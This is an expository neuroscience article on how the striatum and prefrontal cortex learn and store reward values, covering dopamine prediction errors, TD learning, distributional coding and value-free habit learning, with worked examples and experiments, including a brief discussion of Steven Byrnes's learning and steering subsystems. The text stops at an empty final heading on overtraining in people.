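# Learned values in the striatum and prefrontal cortex: what a fixed innate reward signal does and does not protect

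## Primary reward, learned value and the prediction error

Reward learning is the process by which an animal comes to prefer some situations and actions to others because of what followed them in the past. It starts from a few things that are good or bad for the animal without any training, such as sweet food, water when it is thirsty, or the pain of a burn. Neuroscientists call the signal that such an event triggers a primary reward (a negative one for the burn). Much of what animals and people pursue gives no primary reward. For example, neither money nor a light that signals juice relieves hunger or thirst by itself. Such things are attractive because the brain has learned to expect something good after them, and the size of that expectation is a learned value.

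The brain learns values from primary reward, which comes from circuits that the genome lays down. It stores those values in connections that experience keeps changing. Whether unchanged innate circuits can keep learned values from straying far depends on how the brain derives those values from primary reward.

Most of the innate circuits that issue primary reward are in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. They monitor conditions such as hunger, temperature and injury. The striatum, deep in the forebrain, is the input stage of the basal ganglia, a set of linked structures that help to select actions. Experience of reward strengthens or weakens the connections from the cortex onto striatal cells. The frontal cortex, especially the orbitofrontal cortex just above the eyes, is active when an animal compares the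 outcomes it expects. The midbrain dopamine neurons lie between these regions, in two neighbouring areas called the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. According to *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015), they send a global reward signal to both the striatum and the frontal cortex.

### Four things that go by the name of reward

Suppose a thirsty monkey gets a drop of juice. The word "reward" could refer to any of four things in its brain.

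| | What it is | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Innate rule | The standing arrangement by which certain bodily events count as good or bad, and by how much | Evolution and development |
| Primary reward, r | The output of that rule at one moment, as the juice lands | The event and the state of the body |
| Prediction error, δ | The gap between how things are turning out and what the brain expected | Primary reward and learned values together |
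| Learned value, V | An estimate of the reward still to come from a situation or an action | Past prediction errors, and in some cases knowledge of how the world works |

A fixed innate rule can produce a varying reward signal. The same sip yields a large primary reward in a thirsty animal and little in one that has just drunk its fill. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) point out in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that the reward value of a stimulus varies with the animal's internal state and with its experience. Only the variation with internal state belongs to the innate rule, which can contain a clause of the form "when undernourished, reward the getting of food" and remain the same through hunger and satiety. The variation with experience is learned value.

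The prediction error is also different from the reward. When a monkey fully expects its juice, the primary reward is as large as ever, but the error is zero because the juice matches the monkey's expectation. People often confuse the two when they describe dopamine as a pleasure chemical.

Learned value is a prediction of reward, so it can be too high, too low or out of date even when the learning rule and the reward signal both work correctly.

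### The learning rule

The standard account of how errors train values is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the early 1980s, drawing on data about how animals learn. Its aim is to make each value equal to the sum of all the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

V(t) = the expected value of r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …

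An animal that tried to learn this sum directly would have to wait until the last reward had arrived, and remember in the meantime which of its estimates to correct. TD learning avoids the wait. If the values are right, the value of the present moment must equal the reward that comes now plus the discounted value of the next moment. Any gap between the two is a sign of error, and the animal can measure it one step later:

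δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

Here r is the primary reward received in moving from the present situation to the next. V(now) is the current estimate of future reward from the present situation, and V(next) is the estimate for the next one. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The prediction error is δ (delta). The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the error is used to correct the estimate. The arrow means that the quantity on the right replaces the one on the left.

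In a simple invented example, a light comes on, then after a pause juice worth 1 unit arrives and the trial ends. γ is 1, α is 0.5, and every value starts at zero. The value of the time before the light stays at zero because nothing in that time predicts when the light will come on.

| Trial | δ as the light comes on | δ from light to pause | δ as the juice arrives | V(light) afterwards | V(pause) afterwards |
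|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| After many | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the second trial, the value of the light rises from 0 to 0.25 during a step in which the monkey receives nothing. The rise comes from the value of the pause, which is itself an estimate only one trial old. Training one estimate on another is called bootstrapping. It makes TD learning fast and keeps the computation small, but it also means that a mistaken value for the pause would pass back to the light as readily as a correct one. The juice would then move the pause's value back toward the correct one, provided that the monkey continued to the end of the trial.

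### What the dopamine neurons do

The last row of the table has a close counterpart in the brain. In a 1997 article, Schultz and colleagues compared about a decade of recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys with the TD equations. The neurons fired a short burst when a monkey touched a morsel of apple or received a little fruit juice, and the burst did not differ between the two. Each of these responses appeared in 55 to 80 percent of the neurons. A puff of air to the hand or a drop of saline in the mouth did not cause the same burst.

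In one task the monkey had to touch a lever after a small light appeared. Early in training, most of the neurons fired just after the juice. After several days the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light came on, and by then the neurons fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and no juice came, firing dropped well below its resting rate at the moment when the juice should have arrived. That moment came more than a second after the light and no other cue marked it, so the brain must have predicted when the juice would come as well as how much. In a further experiment, the neurons fired at the juice again when it came half a second earlier or later than usual, but firing dipped at the usual time only when the juice was late.

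These results rule out two simpler readings. If the neurons signaled primary reward, they would fire at the juice on every trial, whether or not it was expected. If they signaled learned value, their firing would stay high throughout the pause, because the prospect of juice is still as good as it was at the light. Instead, they fire briefly at the first reliable sign of juice, do not respond to the expected juice itself, and fire less when it fails to come, as δ requires. A later review, *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, adds that the burst at a cue grows with both the probability and the amount of the reward it predicts.

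Dopamine firing that matches a prediction error doesn't necessarily cause learning. An older experiment on rats, by the psychologist Leon Kamin, had already shown that learning depends on some kind of error. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then presents the light together with a sound before the same food, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. The sound and food come together every time, but the light already fully predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from. Psychologists call this blocking. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) single out a study by Steinberg and colleagues that linked blocking to dopamine. The experimenters activated rats' dopamine neurons during a blocking experiment using optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons fire in response to light, and the rats learned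 about the redundant cue. This is the best reason to distinguish the reward r from the prediction error δ, because an artificial error produced learning that the food alone did not.

Schultz and colleagues also pointed out a weakness of such a signal, which is that a single number cannot indicate which reward or cue produced it. An animal that relied on it alone could learn inappropriately, for instance to approach food when thirsty. Other circuits have to track what the reward was.

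Researchers dispute how much of this picture will last. Dudhabhate and Costa count the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors among the most replicated findings in neuroscience, across species, tasks and recording methods. They also think the field is probably moving toward a new paradigm that will either greatly improve TD learning or abandon it. Dopamine neurons that project to different regions behave differently, and many do not show the classic pattern. Some dopamine signals also concern events without reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine release in rats learning that one neutral cue followed another, and found that it tracked errors in predicting the second cue. The two formulas are therefore best treated as a first approximation that works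 well for simple reward tasks. The corrections now under discussion give learned knowledge a larger role in the dopamine signal.

### A learning subsystem and a steering subsystem

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has drawn attention to the question of what a stable reward signal protects. He studies the brain because he expects future AI systems to resemble it. His *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026) divides the brain by whether a part "learns from scratch", meaning that its output is useless early in life and becomes useful only through experience. More than 90% of the brain by volume does so, including the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum, and Byrnes calls these parts the Learning Subsystem. The rest, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which contains reflexes and instincts and sends the reward signals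 that determine what the Learning Subsystem learns. On this view, squirrels and people have broadly similar learning machinery, and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their innate circuits reward it.

Each subsystem needs its own senses. In Byrnes's example, a mouse flees when a dark shape expands overhead, as the shape of a diving bird would. The genome cannot attach that reaction to neurons in the visual cortex, because nobody can know in advance which of them will come to represent birds. The superior colliculus, a separate visual area in the brainstem, detects the shape instead. For the same reason, the innate circuits have no direct access to ideas such as debt or popularity. Byrnes calls wanting to get out of debt a goal, and it arises from innate drives and learned content together.

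Adam Marblestone, who has argued since 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specialised training signals, gives a sympathetic account of the theory in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. He focuses on how innate circuits could respond to things they cannot represent. For example, a scientist who blunders in front of an admired colleague feels shame, although genes do not specify what a colleague is. Byrnes proposes that learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to forecast what the innate circuits are about to do from the thoughts currently active in the cortex. The innate circuits can then take these forecasts as input, following them in some conditions and overriding them in others. If that is right, even primary reward can depend on learned material, and the rule is the only one of the four items in the first table that experience does not change.

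The division is a hypothesis, which Marblestone describes as far from validated in its details. As evidence, he cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had specified those regions in more detail. The finding fits, but a circuit with many cell types could still change with experience. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes lists his likely opponents, including evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the cortex has innate modules of its own. The anatomical division is also less clear than the names suggest. The midbrain is part of the brainstem, so the dopamine neurons are on the steering side, but the prediction error they broadcast includes learned values.

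No one has shown that the innate rule is strictly fixed. Marblestone calls the steering circuits "relatively static" and says they keep some plasticity throughout life, though much less than the cortex. Byrnes accepts that they contain quantities that change without any learning, as a player's health does in a video game. Treating the rule as fixed for life is therefore an assumption, but a useful one, because a fixed rule is the best case for innate circuits keeping behavior on course. If learned values can go wrong under a rule that never changes, a rule that shifts a little offers no better protection.

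Under that assumption, the claim to test is that a fixed innate rule protects only the source of reward, not the values that guide behavior. The formulas already suggest why, since primary reward is only one of the three terms in the error and the other two are learned. Primary reward also arrives too late to guide the choice that leads to it. A monkey deciding whether to reach for a lever has no juice in its mouth yet, so it has to rely on the learned value V. Byrnes may well be right that all human desires come directly or indirectly from the innate reward function, but a desire that came from primary reward can stop leading to it.

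There is a serious argument that a fixed reward rule does protect learned values, though indirectly. Schultz and colleagues note that, under certain conditions, temporal-difference (TD) learning makes the estimated values converge on the true ones. The rule would then protect the learned values by correcting them until they matched it. Roughly, the animal has to keep returning to every situation that matters, the world has to stay stable long enough for the corrections to accumulate, and the cues have to distinguish situations that lead to different rewards. Whether the claim holds depends on how often real brains, in real surroundings, meet those conditions.

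## How the striatum stores learned values

On the standard account, the striatum stores learned values in the strengths of a very large number of connections from the cortex, and a value appears only while a situation is activating those connections. The correction V(now) ← V(now) + αδ instead treats a value as a single number that the brain can look up and overwrite.

### How dopamine changes a connection

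When the light that signals juice comes on, some cortical neurons fire in response to it, while others respond to the room, the lever or the monkey's own posture. Let φ (phi) be the list of their firing rates, with one entry per neuron. This list is the cortex's description of the situation. Let w be the list of the strengths of their connections onto a cell in the striatum. The cell's response is then, roughly, each firing rate multiplied by the strength of its connection, all added up:

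V = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The animal stores what it has learned about reward in w, but V will also change if the cortex starts to represent the same situation with a different φ.

Dopamine alters w. In the usual model a connection changes only when the cortical neuron has just fired, the striatal cell has just fired too, and dopamine departs from its resting level:

Δw = α × input activity × output activity × δ

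Neuroscientists call this a three-factor rule. Dopamine spreads widely through the striatum, so a rule that used dopamine alone would strengthen every connection whenever juice arrived. The input factor limits the change to connections that carried signals about the current situation, and the output factor limits it further to connections onto cells that took part in the response. Juice often comes a second or more after that activity, so models usually add a short-lived tag (an eligibility trace) that marks recently active connections until the dopamine arrives.

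The sign of the change depends on the type of cell. Striatal cells with D1 dopamine receptors promote movement, and cells with D2 receptors hold it back. *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia* (2016) sets out the equations of one model of the pair, in which G ("go") is the strength of the connections onto D1 cells for some action and N ("no-go") is the strength of those onto D2 cells:

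G ← G + αG(r − V)

N ← N − αN(r − V)

Here r − V is the prediction error for a task that ends with the reward. The extra G and N on the right can stand for the output factor, because a cell with stronger connections responds more to the same input. If G and N are both 1, α is 0.1 and the error is +0.5, G rises to 1.05 and N falls to 0.95. An unexpected drop of juice therefore strengthens the push toward the action and weakens the brake on it.

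Real striatal cells fit this scheme only partly. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that the two types have opposite effects on action, yet their activity is highly correlated. If one type simply promoted action and the other suppressed it, one would expect them to be active at different times.

### Blocking, and how a laser undid it

The sum in V = w·φ explains Kamin's blocking result, in which a rat that already expects an outcome from one cue learns almost nothing about a second cue presented with it. Suppose training has raised a tone's connection to 1, while a lamp's is still 0. Together, the tone and lamp predict 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. If sugar water worth 1 follows, the error is zero and neither connection changes.

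The same arithmetic predicts the effect of an artificial burst of dopamine. Suppose the burst adds 0.5 to the error and α is 0.2. (The example omits the output factor because it is the same for both connections.) After one trial, the tone's connection is 1.1 and the lamp's is 0.1. Over further trials, the two cues together predict too much reward, which produces a negative natural error. Learning stops when that error reaches −0.5 and cancels the burst. The tone's connection is then 1.25 and the lamp's is 0.25, so the lamp predicts some reward by itself.

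Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested this prediction in rats in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, beginning with ordinary blocking. Rats learned over 14 or 15 sessions that a sound meant sugar water at a port in the wall. The experimenters then paired the sound with a flashing lamp for four more days. A control group received the same four days of training with an unfamiliar sound, so the sugar water surprised them. A day later, the experimenters presented the lamp without the sound or sugar water. The rats that had learned the sound beforehand spent less time at the port than the controls.

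The experimenters then repeated the blocking procedure with rats whose dopamine neurons they had made sensitive to light. On the four days with the lamp, a laser activated those neurons for one second each time the sugar water arrived. When the lamp next appeared alone, these rats spent more time at the port than littermates that lacked the light-sensitive protein. They also spent more time there than rats that received the laser between trials, so the timing of the dopamine mattered. The difference was clear only on the first of three test trials, and the average over all three narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). No sugar water followed the lamp during the test, so the rats may have quickly stopped expecting it.

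Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the laser made the sugar water itself more rewarding, which would have produced a natural surprise. They paired the laser with one of two flavors that the rats liked equally, and the rats did not come to prefer that flavor.

The laser could also sustain a learned value after the sugar that innate circuits respond to was gone. When the experimenters replaced the sugar water with plain water, or with nothing, control rats soon lost interest in the port. When the laser activated other rats' dopamine neurons at the time the sugar should have come, those rats kept returning much more than the controls, though not quite as much as before. A day later, with the laser off, they still went to the port sooner than the controls.

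It is less certain exactly what these rats learned from the dopamine. A rat might go to the port because the lamp has acquired value, or because it has learned that the lamp and sugar water go together, and time at the port does not distinguish between them. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes three experiments designed to separate these explanations. Cues that came before artificial dopamine bursts failed to acquire value, and the rats instead linked them to whatever event followed, even one with no value. When Chang, Gardner and colleagues (2017) suppressed brief dopamine signals, rats failed to learn about an unexpected reward or about a change of flavor that made the reward no better. These results do not challenge dopamine's causal role in learning, but they suggest that a stored value is only part of what rats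 learn from it.

### Do striatal neurons carry action values?

If connections in the striatum store values, some striatal cells should fire in proportion to those values. Samejima and colleagues (2005), in *Representation of Action-Specific Reward Values in the Striatum*, looked for such cells in macaques that chose freely between two hand movements while the chances of reward for each movement varied. Of the neurons whose firing predicted reward, most followed the value of one movement, and fewer followed the difference between the two values. A neuron that followed the value of the left movement, for example, would fire more when that movement had often been rewarded, even on a trial when the monkey moved right.

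Researchers cannot observe an action value directly, so they estimate it from the animal's history of choices and rewards. After each trial, they usually adjust the value of the chosen action by a fraction of the prediction error and leave the value of the other action unchanged. They then count the neurons whose firing correlates significantly with exactly one of the two values. Several prominent studies using this method classified 10 to 40 percent of striatal neurons as action-value neurons.

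Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied the method to simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, and it classified 42 percent of them as action-value neurons. It also identified 42 percent of simulated neurons that did encode action values.

Action values and the firing rates of drifting neurons both change slowly, over tens of trials, so they often correlate by chance. The standard test treats each trial as independent evidence and therefore greatly underestimates how likely a chance match is. Longer sessions do not fix this. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein compared neural recordings with action values from an unrelated simulation and found that real neurons drift enough for this to matter. The method classified 36 percent of neurons in a monkey's motor cortex as "action-value neurons", and even 23 percent in the auditory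 cortex of anesthetized rats.

A stricter proposed test requires a neuron's firing to match the values from its own session better than it matches values from other sessions. In earlier recordings from the rat nucleus accumbens (the lower part of the striatum) and a structure that it projects to, this test reduced the share of neurons classified as encoding action values from 32 percent to 3.6 percent. The test also misses real cases, detecting only 29 percent of simulated neurons that encoded action values.

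Their other objection applies even if no neuron drifts. A neuron might encode how likely the animal is to choose left, a tendency the animal can learn directly from reward without computing values. In a simulation of this kind of learning, 38 percent of the neurons were misclassified as action-value neurons.

In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021), Shin, Jang and colleagues replied by reanalyzing their own recordings. Using four tests that kept false positives near the expected 5 percent in simulations, they still found action-value signals in parts of the rat striatum and in several other areas, though not in the dorsolateral striatum. They also argued that comparison across sessions can be too strict, because every session of their task alternated between a better left side and a better right side in blocks of similar length, so the values from one session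 resembled those from another. Their answer to the objection about choice tendencies is weaker, because most of the action-value neurons also tracked the sum of the two values or the difference between them, and the difference is closely related to the tendency to choose one side.

In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025), mice turned a wheel left or right to receive stimulation of their own dopamine neurons instead of food or drink. Of 5,109 striatal neurons, 20.2 percent encoded action values by a test that allowed for slow drift. The proportion was highest, at 27.3 percent, in the middle portion of the upper striatum, and only 13.6 percent in the nucleus accumbens, even though the stimulated neurons send most of their dopamine there. This is good evidence that dopamine activity can produce value-related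 firing without natural reward. The firing could instead reflect choice tendencies, because models that learn those directly fitted the mice's behavior about as well as models that learn action values.

Slow drift probably inflated the early counts of action-value neurons, but it is unlikely to explain all of them. Even a perfect action-value neuron would not show that the striatum stores values, because an electrode records the output V and not the connection strengths w. A striatal cell could be passing on a value signal from the frontal cortex, where Shin and colleagues also found such signals. The case that the striatum stores values therefore depends more on evidence that dopamine changes its connections than on the recordings.

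### Optimistic and pessimistic cells

The rule so far trains every cell toward the same target, the average reward. A cue that always brings a medium drink and a cue that brings a small or a large one with equal chance would end up with the same V. Some machine-learning systems can distinguish such cues because they learn the whole distribution of rewards, and a small change to the rule would let the striatum do the same.

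Suppose that a cell's connections change at rate α⁺ when the outcome is better than expected and at rate α⁻ when it is worse. A cue leads to 2 microliters of water half the time and to 6 the other half. The value settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

α⁺(6 − V) = α⁻(V − 2)

so V = 2 + 4τ, where τ = α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻)

With equal rates, V settles at 4, the true average. A cell that learns three times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones settles at 5, and one with the opposite bias settles at 3. If the cue always brings exactly 4 microliters, all the cells settle at 4. The spread of values across cells therefore reflects the spread of the rewards.

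Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (published in Nature in 2025), tested whether the striatum of mice represents the distribution of rewards as well as their average. Thirsty mice learned six odors. Two were followed by no water, two by 4 microliters every time, and two by either 2 or 6 microliters with equal chance. The mice licked as much in anticipation of the fixed amount as of the variable one, so preference and movement are unlikely to explain a difference in neural activity between them. In recordings from nearly 14,000 striatal neurons, two odors with the same distribution evoked more similar patterns of activity than two odors with the same average but a different spread. This evidence comes from patterns across many cells, and individual neurons that tracked the spread were rarer than the neurons' responses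 to the odors alone would predict.

The model that Lowet and colleagues propose has D1 cells encoding optimistic estimates of value and D2 cells encoding pessimistic ones. Imaging each cell type separately supported this. In D1 cells, activity for the unrewarded odors was further from activity for the variable odors than from activity for the fixed odors, as expected if those cells gave more weight to the larger reward of 6. In D2 cells, activity for the unrewarded odors was closer to activity for the variable odors.

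One result fits the standard account less well. Lowet and colleagues used a toxin to destroy dopamine inputs on one side of the brain in five mice before training. On that side, the striatum represented the spread of rewards less clearly but still represented the average. They suggest that some dopamine neurons may have survived, or that the healthy side supplied the average through the cortex. They also mention a more radical possibility, that the brain can learn average values without dopamine. The laser experiments in rats don't rule this out, because they showed that extra dopamine is enough to cause learning, not that learning requires it. But animals failed to learn when Chang and colleagues suppressed dopamine signals, which counts against this possibility, at least for the kind of task they used.

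If the distributional model is right, the value a cell learns depends on both the reward signal and how strongly the cell responds to good and bad surprises. Cells with identical reward histories, under the same innate rule, can therefore settle at 3, 4 and 5 microliters, and further experience of the same cue will not make their values converge. This complicates the idea that reward corrects learned values until they match the reward.

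### Values that change quickly and values that last

The learning rate also determines how long a value persists after the reward stops. When α is 0.5, a value of 1 falls below 0.1 after four unrewarded encounters. When α is 0.02, it takes 114.

The caudate nucleus, a long curved part of the primate striatum, appears to contain both fast and slow learners. Kim, Ghazizadeh and Hikosaka (2014), in *Separate groups of dopamine neurons innervate caudate head and tail*, recorded from monkeys that looked at objects whose values either kept changing or stayed the same. They confirmed Kim and Hikosaka's earlier finding that neurons in the head of the caudate, at the front, learn the values of objects quickly and flexibly, while neurons in the tail learn them slowly and retain them. A difference in α is the simplest description, but separate groups of dopamine neurons also supply the two ends, and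 Griggs, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Flexible and Stable Value Coding Areas in Caudate Head and Tail*, found that the ends receive different inputs from the cortex. Each end may therefore have its own φ and δ.

Values in the tail continue to guide the eyes when looking no longer brings a reward. *The visual corticostriatal loop through the tail of the caudate* (2013) describes monkeys that were free to look at several objects without reward. They looked longer at the ones that had once brought reward. *Primate ventral striatum maintains neural representations of the value* (2021) reports that the lower striatum of humans and monkeys can also retain stable values, still distinguishing good objects from bad ones several days after learning.

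There is causal evidence that the caudate tail directs gaze. *Brain substrates for automatic retrieval of value memory* (2021) reports that inactivating the tail impaired monkeys' habit of looking at valuable objects, and that regions toward the front of the basal ganglia did not carry these long-term values. The tail can affect eye movements through a short pathway. It can inhibit cells in one part of the substantia nigra that restrain the superior colliculus, which helps to move the eyes. *Optogenetic manipulation of a value-coding pathway from the primate caudate tail* (Amita, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports that activating this pathway with light inhibited these cells and made eye movements easier.

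A store that changes slowly is useful to an animal whose surroundings rarely change, since fruit that was good last week is probably still good and a few empty branches should not erase what the animal has learned. It is less useful when an object permanently stops yielding food. The value stored in the head of the caudate can fall within a few encounters while the value stored in the tail stays high. For a while the monkey then has two conflicting values for the same object, and the older one may still guide its gaze.

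## Habits that run without consulting the outcome

When a monkey keeps looking at an object that no longer brings juice, a stored value may be guiding its eyes, or it may just be repeating a movement it has made many times. A new reward can change a stored value, but it is less clear what a reward could change in a movement that is merely repeated. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it depends on what its outcome is worth to the animal now, and a habit if the situation triggers it regardless of that worth. The two can look identical. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food seems to press because it wants the food, but it might press because it always does so in that box.

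### The outcome-devaluation test

In the early 1980s the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed a way to tell habits from actions chosen for their outcomes. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unwanted, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. After the illness, the rat may have to taste the pellets again to discover that it dislikes them, a step called incentive learning. The rat then returns to the lever, and the experimenter counts its presses while delivering no food.

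The last step withholds pellets because a rat that got a disgusting pellet after every press would soon learn to press less, whatever had driven its pressing before. Without pellets, pressing also declines because the expected food fails to arrive, but the same happens in a rat whose pellets are still good. Any extra decline in the rat with spoiled pellets must come from its existing knowledge that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are now bad. If it presses as much as the other rat, this knowledge is not controlling the action.

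Adams found that whether rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want depends on how much they have trained. As *Investigating habits* describes, rats that had not trained far beyond the point of learning the task pressed less once the food had become aversive. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report that rats kept pressing after extensive training. The usual interpretation is that repetition gradually shifts control of the pressing from the rat's knowledge of the outcome to the lever and the box.

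Repetition does not always have this effect, even in rats. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that in many studies actions stayed goal-directed after extensive training, including one in which rats learned two actions that each earned a different food. Most successful demonstrations of habit gave the animal a single action and a single food. Habits also form more readily when a press earns food only after some time has passed than when a set number of presses earns each pellet.

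Habits also depend on the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the striatum. When Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) damaged this region in rats, the rats' lever pressing stayed sensitive to devaluation after training that made other rats' pressing habitual. The region therefore seems necessary for the habit but not for knowing what the lever brings.

### An outdated value or a repeated action

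The devaluation test shows that a habit ignores the present worth of its outcome, but it does not show what the animal has stored instead. On the cached-value account, the animal has stored a number, the value of pressing, and the number is out of date. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, describe this as the standard link between habits and temporal-difference learning. For a single press the rule is:

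V(press) ← V(press) + α(r − V(press))

The rule applies only when the rat presses, so an illness in the home cage leaves V(press) unchanged. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates Adams's test with food worth 1 during training and −1 after it is paired with poison. A well-trained rat therefore returns to the lever with V(press) still at 1, and presses. If α is 0.1, one press without food lowers the value to 0.9, and a second lowers it to 0.81. If the poisoned food had followed the first press, the value would have dropped to 0.8. On this account, the habit is a mistaken prediction that reward corrects once the rat acts and experiences the result.

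Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, propose that a habit contains no prediction of reward at all. Each time an animal takes an action in some situation, its tendency to take that action there grows stronger, whatever follows. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, use a simple rule of this kind:

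A(press) ← A(press) + ε(a − A(press))

Here A(press) is the strength of the tendency to press in this situation, and a is 1 when the rat presses. The learning rate, ε (epsilon), is 0.01 in most of the simulations. Starting from zero, the tendency reaches 0.63 after 100 presses and 0.99 after 500. Another press without food lowers V(press) but still raises A(press) slightly.

The second rule does not include primary reward, r, so good food, no food and poisoned food all produce the same change in A(press). Even if the innate circuits responded correctly to each outcome, they would have no error with which to directly weaken the tendency to press.

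Reward still affects such a habit indirectly, by changing what the animal does. The model in *Habits without Values* includes a goal-directed controller that computes values, and the habit controller learns from every action, whichever controller selected it. An animal that presses a lever many times because it wants the food therefore acquires a tendency to press that no longer depends on wanting the food.

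Repeatedly choosing a new action can undo an old habit, though slowly. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues simulated an agent with two actions, one rewarded half the time and the other never. After 1,000 trials they swapped the rewards. The goal-directed values soon favored the newly rewarded action, but the habit kept favoring the old one until long after the swap, when the agent had begun to choose the new one consistently. In this model, the goal-directed values lose influence as the habit strengthens and regain it after the swap. If they did not regain it, the agent would keep repeating the old action and strengthen the habit further.

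Both accounts predict that an overtrained rat will press for unwanted food, so the devaluation test cannot decide between them. Other evidence favors repetition, but not decisively. Daw and colleagues found that people choosing between options for money tended to repeat their last choice whether or not it had paid. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, people who relied less during training on knowledge of how the task worked were more likely to keep responding for devalued outcomes. If habits were cached values, people who relied more on cached values should also have formed more habits, but the experiments found no separate link. That absence is weak evidence because the measure of cached-value learning may be noisy.

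The accounts could also describe different stages of the same habit. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* accepts that learning from reward may help a habit develop, but argues that a fully formed habit has little in common with reward learning.

### A dopamine signal for actions

If repetition trains habits, the brain needs some signal that an action has occurred. Greenstreet and colleagues looked for one in the tail of the striatum in mice, the counterpart of the caudate tail in monkeys. A thirsty mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard a half-second burst of overlapping tones. Mostly low tones meant that water was available at a port on one side, and mostly high tones meant the other side. In some mice, they destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply this region before training began. Those mice learned more slowly than controls and never became as accurate, though they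 moved just as quickly.

The signal they were looking for is an action prediction error, the term (a − A) in the rule above. It is the difference between the action the animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. It should be large when a mouse first turns left at a low sound and shrink as that response becomes routine.

Recordings with a fluorescent dopamine sensor in the tail of the striatum showed this pattern. Dopamine rose when the mouse turned away from the recorded side, and the rise shrank over training by more than changes in speed or turning angle could explain. When the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same turn produced a larger rise again. An unexpectedly large or missing drink made no significant difference. In the ventral striatum of mice doing the same task, dopamine responded to these surprises, as a reward prediction error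 should.

Greenstreet and colleagues then tested whether the signal drives learning. After 150 ordinary trials, they used light to release dopamine in the tail on one side of the brain while the mouse was at the central port, whenever the sound indicated a turn toward the opposite side. Over the session, the mice became biased toward that opposite side. The stimulation did not affect the choice on the trial in which it occurred, so the bias must have built up through learning. Releasing dopamine in the tail when the mouse reached a side port did not produce this bias. The mice also did not prefer a place where they received the stimulation, which suggests that it was not rewarding in itself.

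Dopamine released in the ventral striatum at the moment of choice did not bias the mice in the sound task. When they could choose freely between ports without a sound to guide them, it biased them toward the port where they received it, but dopamine in the tail of the striatum did not. So the tail signal strengthened a particular response to a particular sound without making an outcome more attractive.

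In the computer model built by Greenstreet and colleagues, a learner with only the repetition signal kept choosing left and right at random, because it had nothing worth repeating. A learner driven by reward prediction errors could master the task without the repetition signal, but learned faster with it. When the model let the reward-trained action weights fade as rewards became predictable, the repetition system took control. Mice showed a similar progression. Switching off cells in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but biased choices more and more once a mouse was getting over 65 percent of trials right.

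These experiments are the best evidence so far that dopamine can strengthen an action regardless of its value, but they do not yet explain habit. None of them made the water unwanted, so the prediction that mice would keep making the trained turns after devaluation is untested. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum also responds to threats, including in some of the same mice, and separate groups of neurons may carry the two signals.

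It is also unclear how far the result extends to the dorsolateral striatum, where Yin and colleagues made their lesions. Dopamine signals tied to movement are prominent there, and Shin and colleagues found no action-value signals in that region in rats. This fits the idea that the region stores tendencies to act without storing the actions' values. But Greenstreet and colleagues recorded dopamine responses to reward in the rear of the region, just in front of the striatum's tail.

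The finding suggests an explanation other than a slowly changing value for why the monkeys keep looking at formerly valuable objects. The caudate tail may store a tendency to look, which the monkey first acquired because looking brought juice. Greenstreet and colleagues note that such associations can last more than 100 days without reinforcement. A low learning rate could produce the same persistence, but if the caudate tail stores a cached value, each unrewarded look should lower that value slightly. If it stores a tendency strengthened by repetition, each unrewarded look would help to preserve the tendency.

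### Overtraining in people

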